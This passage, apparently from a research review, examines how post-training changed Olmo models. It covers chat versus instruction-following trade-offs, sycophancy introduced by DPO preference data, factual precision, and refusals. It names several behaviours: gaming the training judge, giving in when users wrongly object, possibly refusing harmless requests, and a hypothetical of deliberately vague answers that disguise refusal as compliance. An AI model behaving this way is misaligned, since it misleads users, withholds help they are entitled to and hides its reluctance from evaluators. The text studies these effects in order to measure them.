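After DPO, the 32B model gained 7.4 points on AIME and lost 9.5 on AlpacaEval, all that DPO had added. Ettinger and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between AlpacaEval runs, so noise is very unlikely to explain the loss. About a fifth of the training prompts were general chat, scored by the judge model, so including a chat evaluator in the reward was not enough to prevent the loss.

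The cause is uncertain. The model may have learned to write responses that the training judge scored highly but the AlpacaEval judge did not. The extra steps also repeated the same prompts, which gave the model more time to learn such shortcuts. Instruction-following rewards may have contributed too, because they covered 29 per cent of the prompts. Between the two releases, accuracy on IFBench, a harder test of constraints, rose from 47.6 to 68.1 per cent, while the chat score fell by 5 points.

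NVIDIA's models also lost chat quality when they trained on strict instructions, while RLHF improved chat quality but weakened instruction following. DPO likewise raised chat scores and lowered IFEval scores in both Olmo models. In these records, the conflict between scoring well with a judge and obeying precise constraints is clearer than any conflict between mathematics and conversation. It is not inevitable, though, since the 7B Olmo model gained 12 points on IFEval during reinforcement learning without losing chat quality.

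The 32B model's safety score rose by 18 points after DPO, mostly after step 750, although the training had no dedicated safety evaluator. The chat judge may have rewarded refusals of harmful prompts. The model may also have started refusing more requests of every kind, which could raise its safety score and lower its AlpacaEval score. The institute released its checkpoints, so other researchers could test this by counting refusals on AlpacaEval and on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

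### Sycophancy and factual precision in Olmo 3

Other researchers have used the released checkpoints to measure behaviour missing from the developers' tables. Two studies examined Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter version that answers without a long reasoning trace and was also trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model gives in when a user wrongly objects to a correct answer. They chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with eleven different replies, such as a demand to admit a mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent of the time after DPO. The rate then stayed about the same through reinforcement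 learning.

The preference data caused the increase. Half of the pairs had a preferred response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained a student on pairs of this kind, it gave in 35 per cent of the time, and the rate fell to 0.6 per cent when they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. Reading the data would not have revealed the problem, because almost none of the examples showed a user correcting the model.

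Comparing only the SFT model with the finished one could have led researchers to blame reinforcement learning for sycophancy that came from DPO. However, the final stage did not fix the sycophancy. Its rewards for giving correct answers and satisfying constraints may never have tested whether the model keeps to a correct answer under pressure.

Factual precision did improve in the final stage. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, asked the same checkpoints for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia:

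| Stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported, per cent | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7 | 66.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8 | 72.4 |

FActScore averages the share of supported claims in each response and counts a refusal as fully supported, so a model can raise its score by refusing to answer. The overall share of supported claims excludes refusals, and it still rose by 6 points in the final stage. The published figures imply that the model made about 1,700 fewer unsupported claims and 370 fewer supported ones than after DPO, which is a good trade-off for most readers.

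The improvement in the average precision of the remaining answers may reflect better judgement about when to answer, rather than better knowledge. The model declined to write 29 more biographies than it had after DPO. If those biographies would have been almost entirely wrong, leaving them out would explain nearly all of the improvement. On a broader set of 500 subjects, where refusals rose only from 25 to 29, the share of supported claims increased by 1.9 points.

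The reasoning models that Tu and colleagues tested showed less of this caution and seldom left a factual question unanswered. Microsoft rewards such caution directly by giving confident false claims the largest penalty and admissions of ignorance a neutral score. Refusals of this kind should be counted separately from refusals on safety grounds, because declining to invent a biography can be helpful but declining to write the scam warning is not.

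### When a model declines without saying so

A refusal rate would also miss a model that appears to comply but deliberately does poor work. Suppose a model has learned that open refusals lose reward, and a user asks it for the message warning an elderly woman about callers who want her bank codes. The model might agree and then write something too vague to help. Its over-refusal rate would fall, although the user would get no more help than from a refusal.

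A refusal classifier would probably count such an answer as compliance. A judge of helpfulness might score it low, but the score alone wouldn't distinguish reluctance from inability. Researchers could tell them apart by giving the model matched requests that need the same skill and differ only in how sensitive they seem, such as a warning about bank codes and a reminder about a parking permit. None of the stage tables above includes such a comparison.

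Even if researchers found such a gap and saw it grow during reinforcement learning, they would not know its cause. The cause could be a particular reward, the training tasks, or an earlier stage whose effects reinforcement learning amplified. They could attribute the gap to the multi-evaluator reward only if a matched run without the extra evaluators showed a smaller one.
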